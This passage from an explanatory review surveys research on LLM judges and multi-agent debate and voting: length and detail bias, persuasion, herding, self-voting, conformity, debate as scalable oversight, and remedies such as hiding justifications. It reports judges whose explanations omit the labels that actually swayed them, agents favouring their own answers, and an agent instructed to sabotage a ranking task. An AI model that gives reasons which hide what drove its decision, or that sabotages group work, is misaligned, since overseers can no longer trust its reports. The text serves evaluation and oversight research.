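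Some judges still prefer longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges in several languages, people rated some pairs of answers as equally good. When a judge picked a winner from one of these pairs, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 percentage points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less than people did. The results from tied pairs are weaker evidence than tests that fix correctness in advance, because answers that people rate as equally good may not be equally correct.

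So a long wrong justification helps with some judges and hurts with others. Because length is a poor guide to correctness, preferring either longer or shorter justifications is not a sound rule for a selector.

### Detail at equal length

An answer can look thorough because of its detail as well as its length. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied how far judges favour whichever of two answers about an image adds more facts, context or explanation. One question asked for the name of a park. The correct answer was that the image did not show it, while the rival answer gave a name and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model recognised that the image did not show the park's name when asked the question directly.

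GPT-4o, shown two answers, agreed with people's choice 85.3% of the time when people had preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they had preferred the less informative one. A coin toss would have scored 50%. These two rates are enough to estimate both quantities in the model, if we treat the answer that people preferred as the correct one. The more informative answer has the advantage *b* in each case, so

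(*d*′ + *b*)/√2 = *z*(85.3%) and (*d*′ − *b*)/√2 = *z*(26.3%)

This gives a *d*′ of about 0.3 and a *b* of about 1.2. By this estimate, how informative an answer looked affected GPT-4o's choice about four times as much as whether it was the better answer.

Zou and colleagues then limited the comparison to pairs of almost equal length. The gap between the two rates shrank from 59.0 to 44.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Length therefore did not explain most of the preference, so trimming every justification to the same number of words would not remove it.

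The comparison probably overstates how easily detail misleads a selector that looks only for correct answers. The standard instructions for these judges include depth and level of detail as criteria alongside accuracy, so their preference for detail partly reflects those instructions. People's preferences also aren't the same as correctness. The researchers used GPT-4o itself to decide which answer was more informative, so it is unsurprising that its choices closely followed those ratings.

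Earlier work found the same problem. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics problems, in both orders, and it approved an incorrect answer in 14 of the 20 trials. In one example, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

Judges usually explain their choices, and developers may hope to learn from these explanations whether detail decided a vote. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether a judge's explanation mentions something known to have influenced its choice. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each text they added a made-up label about its origin, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. They then swapped the labels and asked again.

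On the everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025 and the other 1950. Swapping only the labels lowered this to 42%, so the labels must have determined at least 30 of the 100 choices. The same swap lowered Gemini's rate from 58% to 42%. GPT-4o also favoured answers attributed to a human expert over those attributed to an unknown source.

None of the judges' explanations mentioned a label. The judges cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead. A truthful explanation can leave out a label that had no effect, but GPT-4o should have mentioned the date in roughly a third of cases.

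The reply format may have contributed to this, because the judge had to give its choice before its reason. Its explanations are therefore much like an agent's justification for an answer it has already chosen.

A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Most judges' explanations still rarely or never mentioned the labels. On everyday questions, however, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date labels in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%. The dates still affected both about as strongly as they affected GPT-4o, with shifts of 37 and 32 percentage points. When judging stories, Gemma never mentioned the dates and Qwen did so only 5% of the time, though both still favoured the newer label.

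A judge is supposed to weigh a justification but not a label, so these studies don't show how often judges conceal the effect of a detailed argument. They do suggest that a judge's explanation may not give the real reason for its vote. The voter in the spectrograph case praised comprehensive reasoning, but that may not be why it voted as it did. A judge might also pick a wrong answer because of its detail and then write only that the answer is accurate.

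*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses the term "rationalization bias" for a judge's tendency to give plausible reasons that did not cause its decision. The paper proposes keeping the evidence fixed, changing a cue that should not matter, and checking whether the ranking or the explanation changes. Shortening the rival answers' justifications and having the judge choose again tests the effect of detail in the same way, without relying on the judge's stated reasons.

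## What discussion and voting among agents add

A separate judge can only choose among the candidates it receives. In many systems, the agents also read one another's answers, revise their own and vote. During these steps, agents can abandon a correct answer or outvote it, but one agent can also point out a mistake that the others would have missed.

### Four ways to lose a correct answer

Suppose the four agents in the potato puzzle discuss their answers and vote. Two of them began with the correct answer, 50 kg, but the system reports a wrong weight. The group could have lost the correct answer in at least four ways, and each needs a different test.

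| Mechanism | In the potato puzzle | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Agent 2 reads the long calculation and switches to 99 kg | The agent no longer switches when the rival argument shrinks to one line and nothing else changes |
| Following earlier votes | Agent 2 sees two votes for 99 kg and adds a third | The agent's vote changes when an experimenter shows it a false tally beside the same answers and arguments |
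| Self-voting | Every agent votes for itself, and the tie-break favours agent 3 | The agent chooses a text less often when the same text carries another agent's name |
| Compromise | The group settles on 75 kg, about halfway | The final answer lies between the first answers, and no agent gave it at the start |

If agent 2 changes its answer after reading agent 3's argument and seeing that agent 4 agrees with agent 3, the argument, the number of agents who agree, or both could have caused the change. To separate these effects, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the other fixed, and few studies have done so.

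### A forceful argument for a false answer

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested persuasion without any voting. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer. One agent received the correct answer and explained it neutrally. Another received a false answer and had to defend it forcefully, using emotive language and expressing no doubt. Both had the same word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300 words. The same model then judged the two texts, which it read in random order, and chose the one it thought was factually correct.

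The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna mainly report a version that counts confident mistakes more heavily:

weighted override rate = total confidence in wrong choices / total confidence in all choices

Suppose a judge is wrong on three questions out of ten, with a confidence of 0.5 each time, and right on the other seven, with a confidence of 0.8 each time. Its plain error rate is 30%, but its error rate weighted by confidence is 1.5/7.1, or 21%.

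The study covered five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The paper plots the weighted rates as curves but doesn't list the figure for each model and length. Most models had their lowest rate at 90 to 120 words. Mistral 7B's rate rose again with longer texts, and the rates for Llama 3.2 and Granite 3.2 8B were higher at 300 words than in the middle of the range. Phi-4 14B's rate stayed comparatively low and steady. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short texts omit detail a judge needs, while long ones leave more room for emotive language.

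Both sides had the same length limit, so the false answer cannot have won because its advocate was allowed to write more. But the researchers always gave the false answer to the forceful advocate, and they did not test two neutral agents or a forceful advocate for the correct answer. The false answers also resemble popular misconceptions, so a judge might have chosen some of them without reading any argument. The wins therefore don't show how much the forceful style contributed. In an ordinary agent system, an agent that makes a mistake usually doesn't know it, and has no instructions to argue harder than the others.

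Discussion can also continue over several rounds. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, found that when GPT-4o faced sustained misleading arguments, it answered only 27.32% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Here too, the experiment included the misleading arguments by design.

Feng and colleagues found that verdicts were less robust when several judges debated. They suggest that a well-structured but false argument may persuade judges who had assessed the answers more accurately, and that an argument that appears early and often may frame the whole discussion. They support these explanations with individual cases, not a controlled test.

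### Early votes and votes for oneself

The standard version of Tian and colleagues' system hid the votes already cast and the models' names. On the GPQA-Diamond questions, the researchers also tried revealing either the votes or the names.

When agents could see earlier votes, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% when they could not. The difference of 13.7 percentage points is about 27 of the 198 questions. The 54.1% is not evidence of herding, because the first vote counts towards the result and a good answer tends to attract both early and late votes. Tian and colleagues also found in the logs that some agents cited the majority when explaining their choice. One agent cited both the vote count and the answer's detail, writing that it "has already received the majority of votes and provides comprehensive coverage of the topic".

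The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the vote count from the effect of the voters' reasons, because agents who saw the votes also saw the reasons. A persuasive reason attached to the first vote could have produced the same increase. Showing agents the count without the reasons would separate the two effects.

Herding matters because it reduces the number of independent opinions. If two of three agents copy the first, the group is no more accurate than that one agent. The paper doesn't report accuracy for the version with visible votes, so it's unclear whether herding led to fewer correct answers.

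When the agents could see the models' names, GPT-5 voted for itself 88.4% of the time, up from 81.0% when the answers carried neutral labels. Ties rose from 14.1% of questions to 23.2%, or 46 questions. In 43 of those, at least two agents had voted for themselves, compared with 22 of the ties in the standard version. The system broke ties by the order of the agents in the settings, regardless of their arguments.

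GPT-5's answer won 40.9% of the time when names were shown and 29.8% when they were hidden. Its own extra votes explain at most part of this difference, because other agents may also have favoured a model with a strong reputation. Self-voting is not necessarily a fault, since GPT-5 did well on these questions alone and often had good reason to prefer its own answer. The rise when names were shown is better evidence of bias, because a name does not show whether a particular answer is right.

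Some systems try to improve a vote by giving more weight to confident agents. This may make the vote worse if arguing raises agents' confidence. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate policy questions and privately estimate their chances of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with estimates of at least 75%, although only one could win. Models that debated copies of themselves, and were told their chance was exactly 50%, still finished with an average estimate of 57.1%. The study measured confidence in winning a policy debate, which is not the same as confidence in a factual answer.

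### When most agents make the same mistake

Ji and colleagues studied cases where correct answers were outnumbered, using 2,450 medical questions and five agents running the same model. In one setup, the open committee, the agents answered separately, read one another's answers, confidence and evidence, and then answered again. A final judge read both rounds and chose an answer. In another setup, the anonymous evidence board, the agents answered only once. A program pooled their evidence, and the final judge saw it without knowing which agent had supplied each point, which answer it came from or how many agents had given each answer.

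On some questions, the agents' most common first answer was wrong, but at least one agent had given the correct one. The open committee chose the common wrong answer in 73.25% of these cases, and the evidence board did so in 59.61%. A majority vote would almost always choose that answer, so both methods avoided it more often than a vote would, though they did not necessarily choose the correct answer instead.

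The evidence board's result is more revealing because the popular mistake still usually won, even though the judge did not know how many agents supported each answer and no agent had read another's work. The agents all ran one model, so a judge using that model would tend to find the same mistake plausible. An answer with more supporters also has more evidence on the board. The open committee's higher rate may reflect pressure from the majority, but its judge also saw complete answers instead of loose evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that pressure.

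| Method | Percentage correct | Tokens used, relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 39.88 | 1.00 |
| Majority vote of five | 41.06 | 4.96 |
| Evidence board | 41.89 | 6.07 |
| Open committee | 42.20 | 10.73 |

The open committee was 1.14 percentage points more accurate than the vote, at more than twice the cost. The evidence board's gain was small enough to be due to chance. In a separate test with five agents and four patterns of communication, Ji and colleagues found that more than 90% of the discussions met the stopping rule after one round. Forcing discussions to run for six rounds used 33 to 49 times as many tokens as a single agent and brought no consistent gain.

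A group may do better after discussion because its agents had another chance to work on the problem. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, controlled for this with teams of ten copies of a small model. In the debate condition, each agent read its peers' reasoning and answered again, for three rounds in total. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems. Each team then reported its most common answer. The tests were GSM-Hard, which puts unusually large numbers into school mathematics problems, and a selection of difficult MMLU subjects.

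| Model and test | Debate (% correct) | Unrelated reasoning (% correct) | Self-correction (% correct) | Selection gap in debate (points) | Agents adopting the most common answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 5.7 | 73.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 32.3 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 9.3 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 13.7 | 85.5 |
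| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 19.0 | 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 24.3 | 70.2 |

Debate never beat self-correction, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The selection gaps ranged from 5.7 to 32.3 points. On the multiple-choice MMLU questions, lucky guesses by the ten agents probably account for part of the gap.

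Bertalanič and Fortuna's figures don't support their conclusion that conformity was the strongest predictor of the gap. The gap was largest where agents adopted the common answer least often, and across the six rows the correlation between the gap and the rate of adoption is about −0.6.

Ministral's result on GSM-Hard looks more like confusion than conformity. Agents with a correct answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses, yet the team agreed less than under self-correction. Accuracy was 27.6 points lower with debate than with self-correction, but it also fell 17 points when the added reasoning was about unrelated problems. Much of the harm therefore came from having extra text to read rather than from its arguments.

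Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) offer clearer evidence of conformity in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* because they controlled who was in the majority. They instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about a scientific topic. Acting as judges in groups of three, the copies read a debate, answered a question about it, and discussed their answers. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the group had to reach a consensus, minority judges yielded 53.8% of the time. Requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because groups whose majority had been instructed to believe the truth did worse after discussion.

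In groups of seven copies of the same model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for those in a wrong minority. When the group mixed different models, the rates were 11.1% for correct minorities and 27.8% for wrong ones, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The instructions for the mixed groups also included different demographic personas, so the variety of models may not be the only reason for the change. Still, agents with different weaknesses have a better chance of recognising an error.

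### Compromise with an expert

A group can also accept that one agent knows the most and still mix its answer with worse ones. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave teams of four agents three ranking tasks from research on human groups. In one, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent received NASA's reasons for the correct order, and the researchers measured how far the team's ranking was from NASA's.

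The teams discussed the items for four rounds. Their error was 79% larger than the expert's alone when they did not know which agent was the expert, and 82% larger when they did, so the information made no real difference. The figures were similarly close on a task about survival at sea (56% and 59%). On a task about choosing a student president, knowing who the expert was reduced the excess error from 99% to 74%, though with wide margins of uncertainty.

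The transcripts suggest that teams did worse than their expert because the other agents sought compromises instead of deferring. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit was of little use because the spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point but still proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon and student president tasks, teams did worse when non-experts proposed more compromises and better when they deferred to the expert. These are correlations, and the results for the sea survival task were not statistically significant. Teams also fell further behind their expert as they grew from two agents to eight.

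Agents can easily compromise on a ranking by moving an item halfway, but they can't choose a midpoint between two answers to a multiple-choice question. Pappu and colleagues also gave teams 100 questions from each of five standard tests. In the version with a named expert, they picked the expert separately for each question, choosing an agent that had answered correctly if there was one.

| Percentage correct | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
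|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.5 | 78.0 | 52.0 | 29.0 | 73.5 |
| Team, expert not named | 86.0 | 76.0 | 51.0 | 28.0 | 63.0 |
| Team, expert named | 86.0 | 83.0 | 60.0 | 36.0 | 75.0 |
| At least one agent correct | 91.8 | 88.8 | 62.3 | 47.5 | 79.0 |

According to the paper's table, teams that did not know who the expert was fell 41.1% short of the achievable accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, (47.5 − 28.0)/47.5. The paper's summary gives 41.1% as the largest loss for teams that did know, which the table contradicts. With the expert named, the shortfall was 24% on that test and between 4% and 7% on the other four. Naming the expert closed more than half of the total gap to the achievable accuracy, so the teams' main difficulty on these questions was working out whom to trust.

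A real system can't name the expert this way because that requires the answer key. Even with the expert named, teams scored 11.5 points below the ceiling on Humanity's Last Exam. They would have reached it by always adopting the expert's answer.

The reluctance to defer has one advantage. When the researchers instructed one agent to sabotage the ranking tasks, the team's results hardly changed. A group that follows whoever sounds most authoritative would be easier to mislead, especially by a detailed wrong argument.

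### When a rival helps the judge

In all these experiments, discussion mostly failed to protect correct answers. The argument for discussion is that a rival has a reason to look for flaws. A judge reading the 99 kg calculation may follow each subtraction without seeing the mistake. If agent 1 points out that 98 kg of water in 99 kg of potatoes is still 99% water, the judge can confirm this with one division.

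Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems argue for different answers, and a less capable judge decides. Their premise is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Early experiments supported this when the debaters knew something the judge did not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued about a text that the judge could not read. Model judges chose the correct answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at arguing for correct answers than for wrong ones.

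Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to mathematics, programming, logic and images. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Debate did better on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. Debate also did better than having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. Most selectors have the same information as the agents, since they read the same question.

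*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines what makes debate useful in that position. One model solved a programming or visual logic problem and defended its solution. Another instance of the same model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was the same procedure without the critic. The gain below is in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights the judge's performance on correct and wrong solutions equally. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself when its verdict was correct.

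| Debater and judge | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more correct ones. Most explanations instead make a judge accept more solutions, whether correct or wrong. The first pair's gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained clear.

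Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a benefit. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the criticism as a claim to check. In the two pairs with no gain, the critics were no better than the judges, and the judges tended to summarise what each side had written. Because both conditions failed together, the study can't show whether one matters more. With only five pairs, other explanations also fit. In a post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they describe the dividing line as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

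A single criticism was enough, since judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94–99% of cases where the critic helped. On the programming problems, a second defender did not help as much as the critic, so the benefit came from independent checking rather than from more text.

Experiments by Carro and colleagues in October 2026 show how much the results of debate depend on the judge. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific developments. Human judges improved from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it, which is not far above chance. They started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Hearing a single advocate brought no improvement. Discussing the debate afterwards in small groups did not help either, with 63.0%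 correct before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Model judges without planted beliefs gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so it did no better than random guessing after reading a correct argument beside a wrong one.

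The debate design may explain part of the difference between these two studies. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so one of them always had to argue for a false statement as well as it could. The critics in the other study chose their own side, so whether they agreed was itself evidence about the answer.

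## Changing what the selector sees and is asked to do

A developer who keeps a model as the judge can hide the candidates' justifications from it, reword its instructions or prescribe how it compares candidates. Some of these changes only make the judge stricter, without making it better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. That does not help a selector that has to return one of the candidates.

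### Hiding the justifications

The simplest remedy is to show the judge only the question and the final answers. In the potato puzzle, it would choose between "50 kg" and "99 kg". The long calculation could no longer sway the judge, but the judge also would not see the line about the 1 kg of solids and would have to work out the weight itself.

Cai and colleagues tested every judge in JUPE with and without explanations, so their results show how hiding them affects judgments when a judge assesses one answer at a time. The table covers five of the 14 judges, first with a plain explanation and then without it. The values of *d*′ come from the signal detection formulas.

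| Judge | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.0 → 40.6 | 7.1 → 6.1 | 1.03 → 1.31 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 10.4 → 41.7 | 4.8 → 19.0 | 0.41 → 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.9 → 46.9 | 10.7 → 28.6 | 0.47 → 0.49 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26.0 → 43.8 | 9.5 → 27.4 | 0.67 → 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.5 → 28.1 | 16.7 → 22.6 | 0.67 → 0.17 |

Twelve of the 14 judges rejected more wrong answers when they could not see an explanation, but many had mainly become stricter. Gemma 3 12B rejected twice as many wrong answers but was no better at telling them from correct ones. Gemini 3 Flash became better at telling them apart, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost most of its ability to do so. Each judge assessed only 180 answers, so differences of two or three tenths in *d*′ may be due to chance.

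The earlier model of a choice between two candidates suggests when hiding is worthwhile. Reading the justifications may raise *d*′, but it also gives the wrong candidate an advantage *b* if its justification is the more convincing one. Hiding them leads to better choices when

*b* > *d*′ with justifications − *d*′ without them

For Qwen3-VL-32B, the right-hand side is about 0.2, so even a modest imbalance between the justifications would make hiding the better option. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it is about 0.5. For Gemini 3 Flash, it is negative, so hiding would help even if both candidates were equally well argued.

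Hiding the reasoning is therefore most likely to help a judge that can answer the question itself but is easily swayed by explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was such a judge for DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, because seeing the reasoning removed most of its ability to tell right from wrong. Hiding is less likely to help a judge that needs the evidence, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, which answered fewer than half of the JUPE questions correctly on its own. It also does little for a judge that is already hard to sway, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Ji and colleagues' sets in which correct answers were outnumbered, hiding the justifications lowered rank AUC by only 0.03. A developer who expects very uneven justifications might accept that loss.

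For a proof, an essay or a program, the text is the answer, so the selector can't be shown the answer without it. Trimming every candidate to the same length would still leave most of the preference for detail that Zou and colleagues found.

### Asking the judge to be careful

Changing the instructions and leaving the justifications in place is easier. Cai and colleagues tried five versions of the judging prompt, each with one extra sentence, on ten judges that saw persuasive explanations. The table gives average rejection rates, with *d*′ and the decision criterion *c* calculated from those averages. A higher *c* means a stricter judge.

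| Extra sentence | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 11.3 | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4 | 14.3 | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5 | 13.3 | 0.51 | −0.86 |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3 | 11.7 | 0.53 | −0.93 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2 | 11.2 | 0.55 | −0.94 |
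| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2 | 11.8 | 0.49 | −0.94 |
| None, with the explanation hidden | 40.2 | 22.5 | 0.51 | −0.50 |

The instruction to be conservative raised the rejection of wrong answers by 6 percentage points, a relative increase of 25%. It undid about a third of the explanations' effect on the criterion. Warnings about bias or persuasion had almost no effect on average. Neither the instructions nor hiding the explanation clearly changed *d*′. The results were much the same when ordinary step-by-step reasoning replaced the persuasive explanations.

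Two judges account for most of the average gain from the conservative instruction. The rejection rate for wrong answers rose by 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B and 21.6 for Gemma 3 4B, but by an average of only 2 for the other eight judges. InternVL3.5-8B's rate fell by 1 point. Gemma 3 12B's gain came only from being stricter. It rejected 48.5% of wrong answers, up from 25.8%, but also 24.8% of correct ones, up from 9.8%, so its ability to tell the two apart (*d*′) stayed at 0.64.

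Cai and colleagues also report that judges accepted 11% more correct answers with this instruction, but the baseline there was showing judges no explanation. When the instruction was added to the same explanations, acceptance of correct answers fell from 88.7% to 85.7%.

A stricter judge is useful in a system that can reject every candidate and start again, or pass the question to a person. It would probably help little when the selector must pick a winner, although none of these experiments had judges choose between candidates.

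Other prompts target the preference for detail directly. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (Cai, Xian and colleagues, 2026) describes UniMASO, a program that tunes the instructions and models of an agent system. During tuning, an evaluator model compares pairs of final answers without an answer key, so it faces the same problem as a selector. The evaluator's prompt forbids favouring "longer, more detailed, or better-formatted responses unless they are also correct".

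That rule gives little guidance when the evaluator can't tell which answer is correct. When both seem plausible, the prompt recommends the answer with clearer, error-free reasoning, which could let a polished wrong argument win. Another UniMASO prompt, for comparing intermediate outputs, calls for enough detail for later agents to build on. The researchers measured the effect of removing four components of the system, but not of removing the rule about length and detail, so that rule's effect is unknown. In Lukassen and colleagues' experiment, an instruction to ignore length did not stop recent judges from penalising padded answers, which gives some reason to doubt that the rule works.

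### Solving the question before judging

A judge that works out its own answer first can compare the candidates with it. In JUPE, a one-sentence instruction to do this raised the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by about 3 percentage points, a relative increase of 13%.

The experiment tested a weak version of the procedure, because the prompt still required the judge to reply with only its verdict, which left no space to write out a solution. The commercial models also ran at their lowest reasoning setting. The experiment measured the effect of the sentence, but we can't tell how often the judges solved the question first.

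Even so, the instruction seems to have worked best for judges that could answer the questions. With the instruction, Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the ten, rejected 37.4% of wrong answers, up from 30.8%, and rejected correct answers about as often as before (5.4%, up from 5.2%). Gemma 3 4B, the least accurate, rejected 10.6 points more wrong answers but also 9.7 points more correct ones.

A developer could enforce the order by asking for the judge's answer in a separate call, before it sees any candidate. A program would then pick the candidate that matches that answer, so the choice would depend on the judge's own knowledge and no justification could influence it. On JUPE's easy questions, checking the candidate against the judge's own answer would have rejected at least 93% of the wrong answers, while judges that read persuasive explanations rejected 77%.

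On the harder main set, however, the judges were right only 52.1% of the time, so the same program would have thrown out many correct answers. It would also have ignored any argument that might have corrected a judge's mistake.

### Weighing competing hypotheses

A judge that favors one candidate early may then look for reasons to agree with it in the rest of the text. In 1999, Richards Heuer described a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to help intelligence analysts avoid this habit. *AgentCDM*, by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, adapts the method for the judge in an agent system.

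The judge first lists the possible answers as hypotheses and pools the facts and arguments from all the agents. It then marks in a table whether each piece of evidence is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis. After reviewing the table for bias, it provisionally picks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, looks for ways to overturn that choice, and reports why it rejected the others.

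In the potato puzzle, the pool would include the statements that the solids weigh 1 kg and that they make up 2% of the final weight. Together these contradict 99 kg, because 1 kg is only about 1% of 99 kg, and they agree with 50 kg. The agents who answered 99 kg could not improve its position by adding supporting statements, because the judge counts only the evidence against each answer. This helps when one candidate is much more detailed than the other.

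The weakness is that the model choosing the answer also fills in the table. If it wrongly accepts that the potatoes lost 1 kg of water, that error counts as evidence against the correct answer, 50 kg. The model could also choose an answer first and then fill in the table to support it, just as agents can write justifications for answers they have already chosen.

Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to follow this procedure. In the first stage, the model earned rewards for a correct answer, the right output format and text that matched the protocol's pattern. In the second stage, a looser reward measured how similar its reasoning was to the protocol, while a simplified prompt gradually replaced the full one. The aim was for the model to keep following the protocol without detailed instructions. Neither reward for following the protocol depended on whether the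 entries in the table were true.

The table below gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Each row uses a different model for the agents.

| Model used for the agents | One agent | Simple vote | Judge, ordinary prompt | Same model as judge, with protocol | Qwen-7B-R1 as judge, with protocol | AgentCDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 67.0 | 67.7 | 70.6 | 74.2 | 78.9 | 79.6 |
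| Llama 3 8B | 66.0 | 66.5 | 65.2 | 68.4 | 76.8 | 76.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.4 | 59.9 | 50.9 | 61.2 | 72.7 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2 72B | 68.7 | 68.6 | 72.1 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 78.1 |

The protocol itself seems to help. When the agents' own model was the judge, accuracy was 3 to 10 points higher with the protocol than with an ordinary prompt. The special training added much less. Qwen-7B-R1, a reasoning model of the same size without that training, came within 1.6 points of AgentCDM in every row and beat it in one.

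Changing the judge often made a bigger difference than adding the protocol. With Llama agents, the protocol raised accuracy from 65.2% to 68.4%, and replacing the Llama judge with Qwen-7B-R1 raised it to 76.8%. A better judge may weigh the evidence better, but it may also answer more of the questions correctly on its own. The largest gains were on the harder MMLU-Pro, where AgentCDM scored 22.5 points above a single Llama agent and 29.3 points above a single Mistral agent. Those comparisons also involve different models as well as different procedures, so they don't show how much of the gain came from weighing hypotheses.

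### Checking the step where solutions part

Two agents that disagree may still agree on most of their reasoning. A judge could then ignore the common parts and whatever follows from the disagreement, and look only at the step where the solutions separate. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system called AgentAuditor, released in February 2026, that works this way:

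1. A model splits each agent's reasoning into single steps.
2. A program arranges the steps in a tree. It turns each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places steps with similar enough numbers at the same point. A step that resembles none of the existing ones starts a new branch.
3. At each fork, the judge receives the shared steps that led there, the next few steps of every branch, and the number of agents on each.
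4. The judge picks a branch after checking facts and arithmetic, logic, and the conditions in the question. It also states its confidence.
5. If its confidence is high, the program drops the other branches and moves to the next fork. If not, the program keeps several branches to the end, where the judge compares the complete solutions.
6. The system returns the answer at the end of the winning branch.

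Suppose one pump fills a 600-litre tank in 3 hours and another fills it in 6 hours. The question is how long they take together. Two agents answer as follows.

| Step | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first pump delivers 600/3 = 200 litres an hour. | The first pump delivers 600/3 = 200 litres an hour. |
| 2 | The second pump delivers 600/6 = 100 litres an hour. | The second pump delivers 600/6 = 100 litres an hour. |
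| 3 | Together they deliver 200 + 100 = 300 litres an hour. | Together they work at the average rate, (200 + 100)/2 = 150 litres an hour. |
| 4 | 600/300 = 2 hours. | 600/150 = 4 hours. |
| 5 | | Check: 4 hours at 150 litres an hour gives 600 litres, a full tank. |
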